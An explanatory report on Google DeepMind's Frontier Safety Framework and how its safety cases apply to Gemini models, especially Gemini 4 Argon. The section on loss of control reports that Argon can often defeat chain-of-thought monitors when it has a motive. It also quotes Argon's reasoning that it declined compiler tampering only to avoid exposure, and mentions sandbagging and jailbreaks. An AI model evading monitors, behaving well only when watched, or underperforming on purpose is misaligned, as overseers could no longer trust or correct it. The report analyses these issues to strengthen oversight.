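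"Unmitigated" may refer to the danger before any safeguards, in which case Google would inform a government about most models that reach a CCL. It may instead refer to danger that the safeguards haven't yet dealt with, in which case a model with an approved safety case would fall outside the clause, because its reviewers had already accepted the remaining risk. Either way, Google would inform the government without asking for its permission, whereas a nuclear operator needs a licence from its regulator.

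The US government has since set up a voluntary process for vetting the most powerful models before release, and Google chose to give the government early access to Gemini 4 Argon, AFP reported. In June 2026, the government had also briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to two Claude models that were already public. A government can therefore sometimes reverse a company's decision to release a model, even when the company didn't need its approval to release it.

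Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed a more regular arrangement in which developers would share their models with a standards body for review up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. In a response collected in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, Eli Tyre asks whether a company could avoid this review by never releasing a model and using it internally to develop more powerful AI. Google DeepMind's framework partly addresses this by requiring approval for high-risk internal deployments. But if the standards body reviewed only models awaiting release, there would still be no outside check on that approval.

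### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, signed a voluntary agreement on frontier AI with President Trump and the heads of other technology companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks in it:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
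2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the process and receives reports from everyone involved.

None of these layers determines who approves a release. An auditor could confirm that Google's reviewers met, received a safety case and recorded their reasons, without judging whether they were right to accept the risk. Such an audit would still improve on the framework, because the auditor would have to find out who the reviewers were and whether they followed the procedure. It would be more useful if the auditor also checked a sample of the evidence, such as records from a red-team exercise.

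The board committee could have more influence, depending on what it receives and when. It can ask the executives to wait if it sees a safety case before release, but if it instead receives a report every three months, the model may already have millions of users by the time the report arrives. The committee has a duty to ensure that the company fixes the problems, but that doesn't clearly give it the power to veto.

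An independent board committee, like a company's audit committee, would exclude the executives whose decisions it oversees. Google's AGI Futures Council would not obviously qualify. Some of Alphabet's directors belong to it, but so do senior managers, and it gives advice on long-term questions.

The accord isn't legally binding, although it leaves open making its measures law later, as Mint's *Sundar Pichai joins Trump, Zuckerberg, Musk to sign White House Super Intelligence* explains. Trump called it "morally binding". A company that ignored it would risk its reputation and perhaps stricter regulation.

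### Accountability under the EU Code of Practice

In July 2025, Google agreed to sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign the code's safety and security chapter commit to assigning clear responsibility for managing severe risks, for overseeing that work at board level and for checking independently that it is effective.

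They also send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. In it, they have to justify why the risks are acceptable and identify conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. They also describe how they decided to proceed, including whether input from outsiders informed the decision.

A Google report that followed the code closely would answer some of the questions the framework leaves open. The AI Office could compare the reasoning with the evidence and ask for more information. The public would learn less, because the code requires developers to publish only a summary, and only when this is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

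## What happens to the safety case after release?

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework allows Google to revise a safety case while a model is in use, and material revisions must go back to the governance function. But the framework sets no interval or deadline for revisions, and it doesn't explicitly require Google to withdraw a model whose safety case no longer holds.

### From "will be updated" to "may be updated"

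| Version | The safety case after release | Reason for an update | Review by the governance body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (February 2025) | "will be updated" | Red-teaming and revised threat models | No mention |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | "may be updated" | Post-market monitoring, if it makes an update necessary | Required for material updates |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | "may be updated" | Post-market monitoring, including information about incidents | Required for material updates |

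In version 2.0, Google DeepMind committed to updating safety cases after deployment. It could choose when to do so, and it didn't have to show the updated case to the body that had approved the original. A separate passage recommended reviewing the safeguards "periodically", using evidence such as misuse incidents, further tests and monitoring statistics. Incidents were therefore already part of the process before version 3.1 mentioned them in the clause on updating safety cases. Version 3.0 dropped the recommendation for periodic review, and later versions haven't restored it.

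Version 3.0 replaced "will" with "may" in its wording on updating safety cases. Google DeepMind now updates a safety case only if post-market monitoring (what it learns about a product after release) makes an update seem necessary. The same version added a requirement that staff submit any material update to the governance function.

That obligation begins only once staff decide to make an update and treat it as material, a word the framework doesn't define. Suppose skilled testers needed 40 hours to get past the safeguards before release, but only 30 in a later test. Staff could record this as a routine correction, or decide that the case still holds and leave it unchanged. Either way, the reviewers might never hear about it. A drop to two hours would be much harder to call immaterial.

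In version 3.1, Google DeepMind added incidents "relating to our frontier safety risk domains" as a source of information. The phrase isn't limited to Google's own models, so an attack that used a competitor's model could count. The company may now revise residual risk assessments as well as safety cases, but the only updates it must submit are material changes to a safety case. A model at the tracked capability level (TCL) for CBRN weapons has no safety case, so staff could raise their estimate of its risk after release without the clause requiring anyone to review the change.

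The framework mentions two kinds of regular review, but neither is a scheduled review of a safety case. Google repeats the residual risk assessment "periodically" for a model at the stealth TCL, with no stated frequency, and reviews the framework itself at least once a year.

It is also unclear what happens to a model while reviewers consider an updated case, or if they reject it. The clause mentions only that the review "might result in updates" to the case or the risk assessment. The framework could be read more strictly, because its conditions for accepting risk apply to "further development or deployment". On that reading, Google arguably shouldn't keep offering a model whose remaining risk is no longer acceptable. But the approval rule concerns deployments that haven't started yet, and the framework has no matching rule for ending one.

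Google may be unable to withdraw a model once it has published the weights, because people who have copied them can go on using them. The framework allows such a release when the company judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. The safety case can't rely on later patches, so it has to hold from the start.

### What can invalidate an accepted case

A safety case for misuse will often assume that attackers are unlikely to get round the safeguards. A newly found jailbreak can suddenly make this false. However, patching jailbreaks is one of the safeguards, so the case may already allow for regular jailbreaks as long as Google patches each one quickly. Staff would then have nothing material to update. A jailbreak that works on any request and survives several patches is more serious. Monitoring could well reveal it, but the clause only permits a new version of the case and does not require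 one.

Outsiders can also make a model more capable by building better software around it. Suppose a model completes a difficult step of an attack in 5% of attempts. A program that detects failures and retries could succeed within ten independent attempts about 40% of the time. The safety case would then be wrong about what the model can do in real use. Google's check on new model versions wouldn't catch this, because the model hasn't changed. A careful safety case would leave a margin for better tools, but staff don't have to repeat the tests when such tools appear.

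*Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on the security of AI agents, argues that safety cases traditionally assume a fairly stable system and changes that people manage, but an agent's prompts, tools and underlying model may all change too quickly for anyone to maintain the case by hand. The paper recommends tracking changed assumptions and any events that invalidate the argument.

Evidence of real misuse may show that attackers are more numerous or more successful than the case assumed. Version 3.1 covers this event most directly, though staff still have to work out whether an incident contradicts the case. In the invented example in an earlier section, the estimate was that people with access to the protected assistant would carry out about one successful attack a year. One success in the first six months would be consistent with that estimate, but the chance of three or more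 would be only about 1.4% if the estimate were right. Nobody should wait for three successes when an attack could kill thousands of people, so staff have to use failed attempts and blocked requests as evidence.

A rival's release will often make a safety case easier to defend, because the framework allows Google to count only the risk its own model adds. But Gemini may add more risk than before if attackers use the new model to write better jailbreaks for Gemini, or to do the one step that Gemini can't. The assumption that the market hasn't changed since approval would then be false. Version 2.0 of the framework dealt with this more clearly, since a revised threat model was itself a reason to update the case. Under version 3.1, an update depends on whether staff treat news about competitors as post-market monitoring, which usually means watching one's own product.

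The framework is clearest about wider deployment. After a public launch, Google can no longer assume it knows who the users are, and the launch needs its own approval. The rule is less helpful when an existing product gains users. Growth from 10 million to 100 million users could mean ten times as many potential attackers, but it involves no proposal for a new deployment that the governance function could review.

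### Safety cases that change with the system

Barrett and colleagues think a safety case should state what would invalidate it. They want developers to specify which events would require a new assessment and how they will use data from real use to update the risk estimates. They also think the case should specify what it covers, such as a particular model version, type of deployment and level of capability. They note that operators in aviation, rail and nuclear power maintain their safety cases throughout a system's life.

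The reviewers call the four-month limit in Google DeepMind's scheming safety case informal because it isn't tied to anything measurable. If a successor to Gemini 2.5 Pro had gained the abilities that model lacked after two months, the limit would not have expired for another two months. The reviewers write that even a well-constructed safety case "degrades silently" without a defined way of maintaining it.

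*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) sets a stricter standard for automated vehicles, under which a deployed vehicle should never be without a valid safety argument. Engineers therefore use data from the road to update the argument before an unreasonable risk emerges. New laws, technical standards and safety mechanisms can also prompt revisions.

A safety case that developers keep revising in this way is often called a dynamic safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides a template for one. The template's main claim is that a system remains acceptably safe after a particular update. To support this claim, the developer shows that staff followed the procedure for making changes, that the new version did not do significantly worse than the old one on safety tests, and that measurements from real use are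 within limits set beforehand. The developer also records who approved the revised case.

Setting the limits beforehand matters because a developer might otherwise relax one after the system exceeds it. The comparison with the previous version is weaker evidence, since a small test may miss a real decline. Lee and colleagues' case study, an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders, used a different template, so it didn't test this one.

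Some systems already connect a safety case to monitoring. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes SMIRK, an automotive system that monitors for inputs that differ from its training data. Such inputs may mean the system is operating outside the conditions its safety case covers.

### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, requires developers to use safety performance indicators. An indicator is a measurement with a threshold, linked to a particular claim in the safety case. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that the claim counts as violated once the measurement crosses the threshold. A claim can still be false when the measurement hasn't crossed the threshold.

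*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) tests the idea in a driving simulator. The example is software that recognises roadworks, and one claim in its safety case concerns how well it detects traffic cones. In tests before deployment, it detected 2,334 cones and missed 106, a detection rate of about 95.7%. The indicator is the share of nearby cones that the software misses in each frame of the simulation. A frame counts as a violation if that share exceeds a set threshold. If the threshold were 20%, missing three cones out of ten would be a violation.

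The method then groups the frames into windows. For a window with *r* good frames and *s* violations, it calculates three numbers that add up to one:

- belief that the software is keeping within the threshold: *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2)
- disbelief: *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2)
- uncertainty: 2/(*r* + *s* + 2)

Ten frames with no violations give a belief of only 83%, with 17% uncertainty, because ten frames aren't much evidence. A window of 100 frames with three violations gives 95% belief, 3% disbelief and 2% uncertainty.

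Good windows gradually raise confidence in the claim about cone detection, while violations lower it immediately. Herd and colleagues chose this method over ordinary statistical updating because it responds faster to violations. With ordinary updating, adding ten missed cones to the original count would only lower the detection rate from 95.7% to 95.3%, even if the software had missed all ten in the last minute.

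The simulation demonstrates the calculation under unusually easy conditions. The simulator records where every cone is, so the researchers could count the ones the software missed. On a real road, they would need another sensor or someone to check the video later. They also assumed the windows were independent, which would be doubtful if several in a row came from the same patch of fog.

Developers of language models face a similar counting problem. Google can count the dangerous requests its filters block, but it needs another way to find the ones that get through. In the misuse safety case by Clymer and colleagues, a red team keeps attacking the system after release, and the developer can see which attacks succeed. The red team also looks for jailbreaks on social media and black markets, as real attackers would.

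That safety case has the same three parts as the cone example. The indicator is the estimated risk one month ahead, the threshold is *T*, and the claim is that the assistant won't push the risk above *T*. Suppose *T* is one extra successful attack a year, today's estimate is 0.7 and next month's forecast is 1.0. The company has to act now, because it has allowed itself a month to fix a problem.

The forecast is a leading indicator, which gives warning before harm occurs. A count of successful attacks would be a lagging indicator. UL 4600 doesn't allow developers to rely on lagging indicators alone, whereas the incidents that Google DeepMind added in version 3.1 may include attacks that have already succeeded. The current framework allows Google DeepMind to use leading indicators but doesn't require it.

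Automatic thresholds will produce some false alarms. If a safety case has 20 independent indicators and each has a 5% chance of crossing its threshold by accident in a given month, there will be at least one false alarm in about 64% of months. Reviewers who had to reconsider the whole case each time might soon stop taking the alarms seriously. Leaving everything to judgement risks missing real problems, because people who want to keep a product on sale may decide that bad news isn't important enough to report.

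Agreeing on a range of responses in advance can limit both problems. Ratiu and colleagues' examples go from lowering vehicles' speed to restricting where they can drive to grounding the whole fleet. An AI developer could similarly tighten its filters, limit a feature to verified users or suspend access. Ratiu and colleagues also suggest monitoring the indicators themselves. If a vehicle crashes when none of the lower-level indicators has crossed its threshold, the set of indicators has a gap, and the engineers may need to add another.

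## How has the procedure been applied to Gemini models?

Since February 2025, Google DeepMind has reported that several Gemini models crossed an alert threshold, which calls for a response plan. It has not reported that any model in the table below definitely reached a critical capability level (CCL), a finding that would require a safety case. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released in two stages in autumn 2026, came closest.

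For each release, Google DeepMind publishes a model card, a short document on how it built and tested the model. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists each card with the date it was last updated.

| Model | Card last updated | Framework version | Threshold finding | Public safety case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 June 2025 | 2.0 | Cyber alert threshold reached; CBRN CCL not reached | One, on scheming, in a research paper |
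| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | 2.0 | CBRN alert threshold reached | None known |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3.0 | Cyber alert threshold reached; cyber CCL not reached | None known |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 3.0 | Cyber alert threshold reached; cyber CCL not reached | None known |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 3.1 | "Cannot rule out" approaching the cyber CCL, the CBRN CCL (biological information) and the stealth TCL | None known |

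### Gemini 2.5

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card in March 2025, a few weeks after adopting the safety case rule. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later Google had still not published a card. Fortune described this as an apparent violation of Google's promises, including one at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to be open about what its models can do and how it assesses their risks.

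When the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card eventually appeared, an AI governance expert called it meagre and worrisome, Fortune reported. Google replied that it would release a fuller safety report once per model family. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) scheduled the next technical report for after the 2.5 series became generally available. Version 2.0 of the framework required approval of a safety case before general availability, so if Gemini 2.5 Pro had needed one, outsiders would have seen the detailed evidence only after the approval decision.

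The same expert worried that Google might stop publishing separate results for versions fine-tuned for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model. This matters particularly for the cyber CCL, because a version trained for security work could be much closer to the threshold than the general model whose results are public.

Google reported in June 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed the alert threshold for cyber attacks, and that it was speeding up work on safeguards in case a later version reached the CCL. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (1 August 2025) reported that Deep Think, a version that spends longer reasoning before it answers, had crossed the alert threshold for CBRN weapons. Neither finding required a safety case.

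Gemini 2.5 Pro is nevertheless the only model in the table with a public safety case, the inability argument about scheming. Although this wasn't an example of the approval rule being applied, publishing the case was useful because outsiders could examine the reasoning. Barrett and colleagues note that confirmation bias and conflicting incentives can weaken developers' safety cases for their own systems.

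### Gemini 3 and the Flash models

Gemini 3 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold in November 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it three months later. According to the 3.1 Pro model card, as quoted by ConductAtlas, the newer model was better at cyber tasks than its predecessor but did not help attackers enough to reach the CCL. Google said it was continuing to deploy mitigations.

Google's leading models therefore stayed between the alert threshold and the CCL from June 2025 until at least February 2026. The warning may have come early, as a safety margin should. But Google also redefined the cyber CCL in September 2025, so the findings for 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro aren't directly comparable. A model close to the old CCL might not be equally close to the new one.

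Google published no card for a new Pro model between February and October 2026, but it released four Flash models (its faster, cheaper line) in less than four months, from Gemini 3.5 Flash in May to 3.8 Flash in September. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, the July card, says the company had "recently strengthened the mitigations across Frontier Safety". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, from August, uses the same words. The wording doesn't make clear whether Google had strengthened its safeguards twice or was describing the same change again, or which risk had prompted it.

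These cards also refer readers to earlier ones for some details. A reader who wants more on the limitations of 3.7 Flash has to go to the 3.6 card, which refers to the 3.5 card. This avoids repetition but makes gradual change harder to follow.

### Argon's release in two stages

Google announced Argon on 30 September 2026 and began giving it to trusted cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, said the company would release it "without cyber guardrails" to trusted defenders and its own teams (Hindustan Times, *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet*).

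The guardrails hinder defenders because finding and confirming a weakness takes much the same steps whether the goal is to repair it or exploit it. Google said it had used Argon to find a flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide. According to The Indian Express, the flaw exposed sensitive personal information, and other frontier models had missed it.

Google also said it would collect feedback from early testers while it improved the guardrails. On 13 October it opened Argon to developers and to subscribers of its AI Pro and Ultra plans. The Italian technology site Punto Informatico (2026) reported that Google widened the Fairwind Program at the same time. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a post on Google's safety work, appeared the same day. By Zvi's count, the new model card was 14 pages long and the safety report was 217.

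Argon was therefore in use in three settings that had different safeguards and that the framework treats differently. The last column of the table assumes that Argon had reached the cyber CCL and the stealth tracked capability level (TCL), though Google has not said so.

| Who uses Argon | Cyber guardrails | What version 3.1 would require |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted defenders outside Google | Off | Approval of the residual risk, including a safety case |
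| Google's own teams | Off | Nothing for cyber misuse; approval of high-risk uses because of the stealth TCL |
| Subscribers and developers | On | Approval of the residual risk, including a safety case for this wider release |

A safety case for the defenders' access would have to depend on who they are, how Google checks them, how well they protect their accounts and whether anyone would notice abuse, because it couldn't rely on Argon refusing to help with cyber attacks or on filters that block such help. Suppose 2,000 people had access and criminals stole one account in 1,000 each year. Google could then expect two stolen accounts a year, with about an 86% chance of at least one. Google would have to show that it could shut down a stolen account before the thief did serious damage.

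The benefits are also greater in this setting, since defenders can use Argon to repair weaknesses before anyone exploits them. The framework doesn't list benefits as a factor, but a reviewer could treat the repairs as a reduction in risk, because they may prevent more attacks than the release causes.

An unrestricted Argon working on Google's defences would seem to count as a high-risk internal deployment. The main concern would be the model's own behaviour, because it would have access to systems that are supposed to contain it.

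### What Google found about Argon's capabilities

Google wrote that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" the three levels in the table, where "unmitigated" means without its safeguards. Zvi, who quotes the passage, describes Argon as "potentially crossing key thresholds", and some press accounts went further and discussed whether it had reached them. Google's wording is weaker, because a model can approach a level without reaching it, and Google said only that it couldn't rule out the model approaching them.

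The CBRN finding is also narrower than the CCL. It concerns only information that might help someone carry out a biological attack, not chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attacker would also need materials and practical skill to produce and release a biological agent. Google nevertheless described the possible result as information with "severe harm potential".

Google DeepMind's safety report covers threat models, capability tests and outside testing for each of the misuse risks. The chapters on whether Argon can help with CBRN weapons, cyber attacks and manipulation fill 34 pages, while the chapter on misuse safeguards fills eight. Page counts are a crude measure, but the balance is notable because a safety case for a model at a misuse CCL would depend mostly on the safeguards.

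Argon can write up to one million tokens (pieces of words) in a single answer, up from 64,000. This gives it more room to work through a problem, so tests that stopped it at the old limit could have underestimated what it can do. The report has a general section on elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform at its best in tests, and another in the cyber chapter.

#### AI research

Google also assessed how far AI had automated its own research. It found that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but that some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved.

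The lack of any significant acceleration is consistent with Argon being below the CCL for accelerating AI research, and the continuing need for human researchers is consistent with it being below the CCL for automating that research.

The qualification "end-to-end" matters because Google could truthfully report little overall acceleration even if one part of the work had become much faster. If a model halves the time researchers spend writing code, but coding takes up only a fifth of a project, the project gets about 10% shorter. Progress could speed up quickly if models later took over the other parts too, which is a reason to keep measuring the parts separately.

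### The safeguards against misuse

Google gave few details of its safeguards, for reasons of commercial secrecy according to Zvi. From his summary they include:

- training the model to behave safely, and filtering the data it learns from;
- classifiers, which are separate models that look for dangerous requests and answers;
- probes that look for warning signs in the model's internal activity;
- fixed rules that search for known patterns, including YARA rules, which security analysts normally use to recognise malicious software;
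- monitors that read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering;
- action against the accounts of people who misuse it.

According to Punto Informatico, three of these layers work in real time. Google first analyses the request and the surrounding conversation. Components inside the system then look for dangerous inputs that appear harmless, and a monitor follows Argon's reasoning and can stop a conversation that becomes a problem.

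Using several layers helps most when they fail for different reasons. If three layers each miss 10% of dangerous requests independently, only one dangerous request in 1,000 gets past all of them. But if one disguise gets past all three and attackers use it in 2% of their requests, at least one in 50 gets through, twenty times as many. A safety case would need evidence about shared weaknesses as well as a result for each layer.

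Google tested whether the safeguards respond to the full range of dangerous requests (coverage) and whether they still work when someone tries to get round them (robustness). The report's chapter on safeguards gives coverage results for cyber attack and CBRN weapons, and robustness results for cyber attack and chemical and biological harm. It has no equivalent headings for manipulation, which Google didn't include among the levels it couldn't rule out.

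Google says Argon blocks more CBRN requests than earlier models. This is encouraging, but the comparison doesn't establish how much risk remains. Zvi found the safety report as a whole frustrating because he often had no way to tell what a score meant.

He also accuses Google of some spin. He writes that in several places the company compares Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on one measure and Gemini 3.1 Pro on another, so that Argon always comes out ahead. His clearest example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which the framework does not cover. Switching comparison models this way would be more serious in a safety case, because it can hide a safeguard that has got worse.

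#### Prompt injection

The most precise published figure is for prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or piece of code, hoping that an AI system working for another person will follow them. Punto Informatico reports that Argon followed such instructions in 0.7% of Google's test cases, and Zvi calls its resistance world class.

Even a 0.7% success rate leaves a risk for an agent that reads a lot of text. If the agent encounters 100 hidden attacks, and each independently has a 0.7% chance of working, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 50%. The rate is also little evidence about misuse, where the attacker is the user and asks for help directly, because a model could ignore almost every instruction hidden in an email and still be easy to jailbreak.

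### Outside testing

Google reports separate outside tests of Argon for CBRN weapons, cyber attack and manipulation. In the chapters on loss of control, the assessments of capability levels, AI research and overall risk have no headings for outside tests. Outside testers would find loss of control harder to examine because much of the risk comes from how Google uses Argon internally. They would need to know what the model can access on Google's systems and who monitors it.

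The limited release was also a source of evidence, because two weeks of use by security experts could reveal abilities that Google's tests had missed. Google said it would use the feedback to improve the guardrails. Defenders using the version without cyber guardrails could show what Argon was able to do, but their ordinary work couldn't show how well the guardrails would hold against an attacker. Google needed red-team exercises or other testers using the restricted version to find that out.

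If Google changed the guardrails between the two stages, the results for the version it tested first may not apply to the one it released on 13 October. If the guardrails became stronger, the earlier results would normally overstate the risk. But a change that reduced false alarms for legitimate users could also have let through harmful requests that the earlier version blocked.

### Loss of control

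Google DeepMind expanded its work on misalignment considerably in a year. In November 2025, it described misalignment as an "exploratory area" in its report on Gemini 3 Pro. For Argon, it ran new assessments of the risk of losing control of its models and of their alignment propensities, meaning how they tend to behave. It said the speed of progress called for "greater transparency and accountability to the public".

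The loss-of-control assessment is the part of the report that most resembles a safety case. It has sections on its main findings, scope, supporting details and key assumptions. Stating the assumptions is particularly useful because a reviewer can then ask what would happen if one were false.

Chain-of-thought monitoring appears to be central to Google's defences, and the company calls it one of its most effective techniques. Software checks the model's reasoning and actions, and a dedicated team responds when the software finds something suspicious. Google treats this as a second line of defence, in case training hasn't made the model behave as intended.

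Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only if that reasoning reveals what the model is doing. According to Zvi, Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but the model can often defeat the monitor when it has a motive. Hiding its reasoning makes it worse at hard tasks. Suppose Argon could carry out a difficult act of sabotage 60% of the time if it reasoned openly, but only 5% of the time if it hid its reasoning. A monitor that caught every open attempt would then greatly reduce the danger.

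That argument doesn't cover easy tasks, which Argon could perhaps do just as well without writing anything revealing. The CrowdStrike failure suggests that severe harm doesn't always require a difficult plan, so a safety case based on monitoring would also need controls on simple actions with large effects, such as requiring a person to approve any change to an important system.

Google avoids training Argon against the monitors, because a model punished for suspicious reasoning might learn to hide the reasoning without changing its behaviour. It has also urged other developers to keep their models' reasoning readable. Zvi thinks that precautions like these have so far prevented meaningful damage to monitoring, but that monitoring is getting harder for other reasons.

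#### Evidence from a model that recognises tests

Because Argon is aware of being evaluated, its reasons for behaving well matter. Zvi quotes one line of reasoning in which it considers tampering with a compiler, the program that turns source code into working software. It decides against this because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper".

Argon behaved well, but its stated reason was that researchers would find out, so it would have less reason to behave well if it thought nobody was watching. One line can't show how often Argon reasons this way, or whether the stated reason led to its choice. But a pass rate would count this case as a success, so a reviewer should want to see the reasoning behind the results too.

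Google devoted part of its CBRN chapter to evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance, an improvement on the Gemini 2.5 Pro safety case. The cyber chapter has no separate heading for these topics, although a model that hid its hacking ability would be just as hard to assess.

### Does "cannot rule out" trigger a safety case?

Read literally, version 3.1 doesn't require a safety case for Argon. Google DeepMind requires one "where the model has reached a CCL" (critical capability level), and Google didn't report that Argon had. Being unable to rule out that a model is approaching a CCL is much weaker than finding that it has reached one.

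"Approaching" a CCL sounds more like crossing an alert threshold than reaching the CCL itself. If so, Google needed a response plan, and the new safeguards could have been part of it. The framework allows the company to apply safeguards before a model reaches a CCL, so the safeguards don't prove that Google treated Argon as having reached one.

Read literally, the framework has one rule for a model whose assessment "indicates" that it has reached a level and another for a model whose assessment indicates that it has reached none, but no rule for an inconclusive assessment. Suppose experts thought there was a 40% chance that a model had reached the cyber CCL, and that releasing it with untested safeguards would lead to ten extra successful attacks if it had. The expected number of extra attacks would be four, and treating the model as safe because nobody had proved the danger would ignore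 that risk.

The low-risk exception handles the same kind of uncertainty more cautiously by requiring reviewers to assume that an untested model has reached a CCL. It would be odd to make that assumption for a small private test but not for a public release after an inconclusive assessment. This is a good argument for reading "reached" broadly, though that reading isn't explicit in the text.

Anthropic took the precautionary approach in May 2025, when it applied its ASL-3 safeguards, a stricter level of protection, to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. Google could adopt the same rule by adding a few words to the framework, such as "has reached, or may have reached".

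Argon's status under the stealth TCL is even less clear because the level is itself defined by what Google can't rule out. A model reaches it when its abilities mean that Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. Google couldn't rule out that Argon was approaching this level. If Google had been unable to rule out the harm itself, Argon would have reached the level.

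### Which rule covered the September release?

Google hasn't publicly identified the clause that it relied on when it gave Argon to outside defenders, and three explanations fit what it did.

Google may have completed the capability assessment before 30 September and concluded that Argon had not reached any level. Under the framework, the risk would then have been acceptable without further review, and the restrictions would have been a voluntary precaution. Or Google may have treated Argon as being at one or more levels and obtained approval for a release to vetted users. If it assumed that the model had reached a critical capability level, the reviewers would also have needed a safety case.

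The third possibility is the low-risk exception, which allows a release before the assessment. The framework's example, "a small number of trusted testers", resembles the first Fairwind users, and Google referred to early testers. But removing the cyber guardrails makes it harder to call the release low-risk, because the reviewers would have to accept the danger of a fully capable and largely unrestricted hacking model. The exception also fit poorly once Google widened the programme.

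The exception is probably the least likely of the three. Google restricted Argon because of its cyber capabilities, so it already knew a good deal about them, and two weeks is a short time to run and write up the tests in a 217-page report. But this is an inference from the timing, and it doesn't help to choose between the other two.

### Was there a safety case for Argon?

Google published much of the material that a safety case for Argon would use. None of the headings in the report's chapters on misuse and loss of control mentions a safety case, and Google's summary of the threshold findings refers instead to new mitigations and a "holistic risk assessment". Google may have an internal safety case, or it may have none if it decided that Argon hadn't reached a CCL.

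The report contains much of what a misuse safety case would need, but spreads it over separate chapters. One part covers what Argon could do for an attacker, and another covers how well the safeguards work. A safety case would combine them into an estimate of the remaining risk. The chapters have conclusions, but the report has no heading for such an estimate. The misuse chapters also lack the separate list of assumptions that Google provided for loss of control.

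A safety case could also have argued from marginal risk, claiming that Argon adds little danger beyond what rival models already pose. Hindustan Times reported that Argon tied with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and xAI's Grok 4.7 on CWE-bench, a test of repairing security weaknesses. That would support the argument, but the test measures repair, not attack, and doesn't cover the rivals' safeguards. Google's statement that Argon found a flaw other models had missed would weaken the argument, since an attacker might use Argon to find such flaws too.

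Even less is publicly known about the review. Google has described its threat models, tests and safeguards, but it hasn't said publicly which body accepted the risk for either stage of the release, when it did so or whether it asked for changes. The closest thing to a decision rule is the model card's statement that red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds", which Zvi didn't find reassuring. The phrase implies that Google had set pass marks for those tests, but it appears with the results for Google's general content policies, not with the frontier safety findings, so it probably doesn't describe the review of severe risks.

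Google has never promised to publish its safety cases. Google DeepMind says on its framework page that readers can see "the full results from our evaluations and mitigation plans" in its safety reports. Those results and plans are inputs to an approval decision, so the company could publish all of them without revealing why its reviewers found the remaining risk acceptable.

By 23 November 2026, Google had listed one Gemini model card newer than Argon's, for Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, dated 5 November. Argon's card still had its October date, and the list included no other Gemini 4 model. If Google keeps to its practice, announced in 2025, of publishing one full report per model family, a later and more capable Gemini 4 model might come with only a short card.

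## How does it compare with safety cases in nuclear power, offshore oil and aviation?

Companies in Britain's offshore oil and nuclear industries write their own safety cases, as Google does. The main difference is that they can't operate unless a public regulator agrees that the case is good enough. In military aviation, an aircraft with a completed safety case caught fire in flight, and an inquiry found out what was wrong with the case.

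### Offshore oil after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, explosions and a fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. One shift had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and put a cover over the opening. The next shift didn't know the valve was missing and started the pump. Gas condensate, a light and very flammable liquid, escaped past the cover and caught fire. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping into the connected pipelines, which made the fire worse.

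Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in 1990. Government inspectors had visited Piper Alpha shortly before the disaster, and he found their inspections superficial. He recommended that every operator be required to show, in a safety case, that it had identified the major hazards on its installation and had them under control. He also wanted to take offshore safety regulation away from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's general regulator of workplace safety, took it over.

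The current rules are in *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. Before starting production, an operator must send the regulator a safety case at least six months ahead, or less if the regulator agrees, and have it accepted. According to older HSE guidance, operating without an accepted safety case is an offence. *Environmental Component of the Safety Case*, from Oil and Gas UK Environmental Legislation, names the Offshore Major Accident Regulator as the current regulator.

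The operator has to demonstrate that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, evaluated the risks and taken suitable measures against them. "Major accident" has a legal definition that includes, for example, a fire or explosion with a significant potential to kill or seriously injure someone on the installation. The word "severe" serves a similar purpose in Google DeepMind's framework, but the framework doesn't define it.

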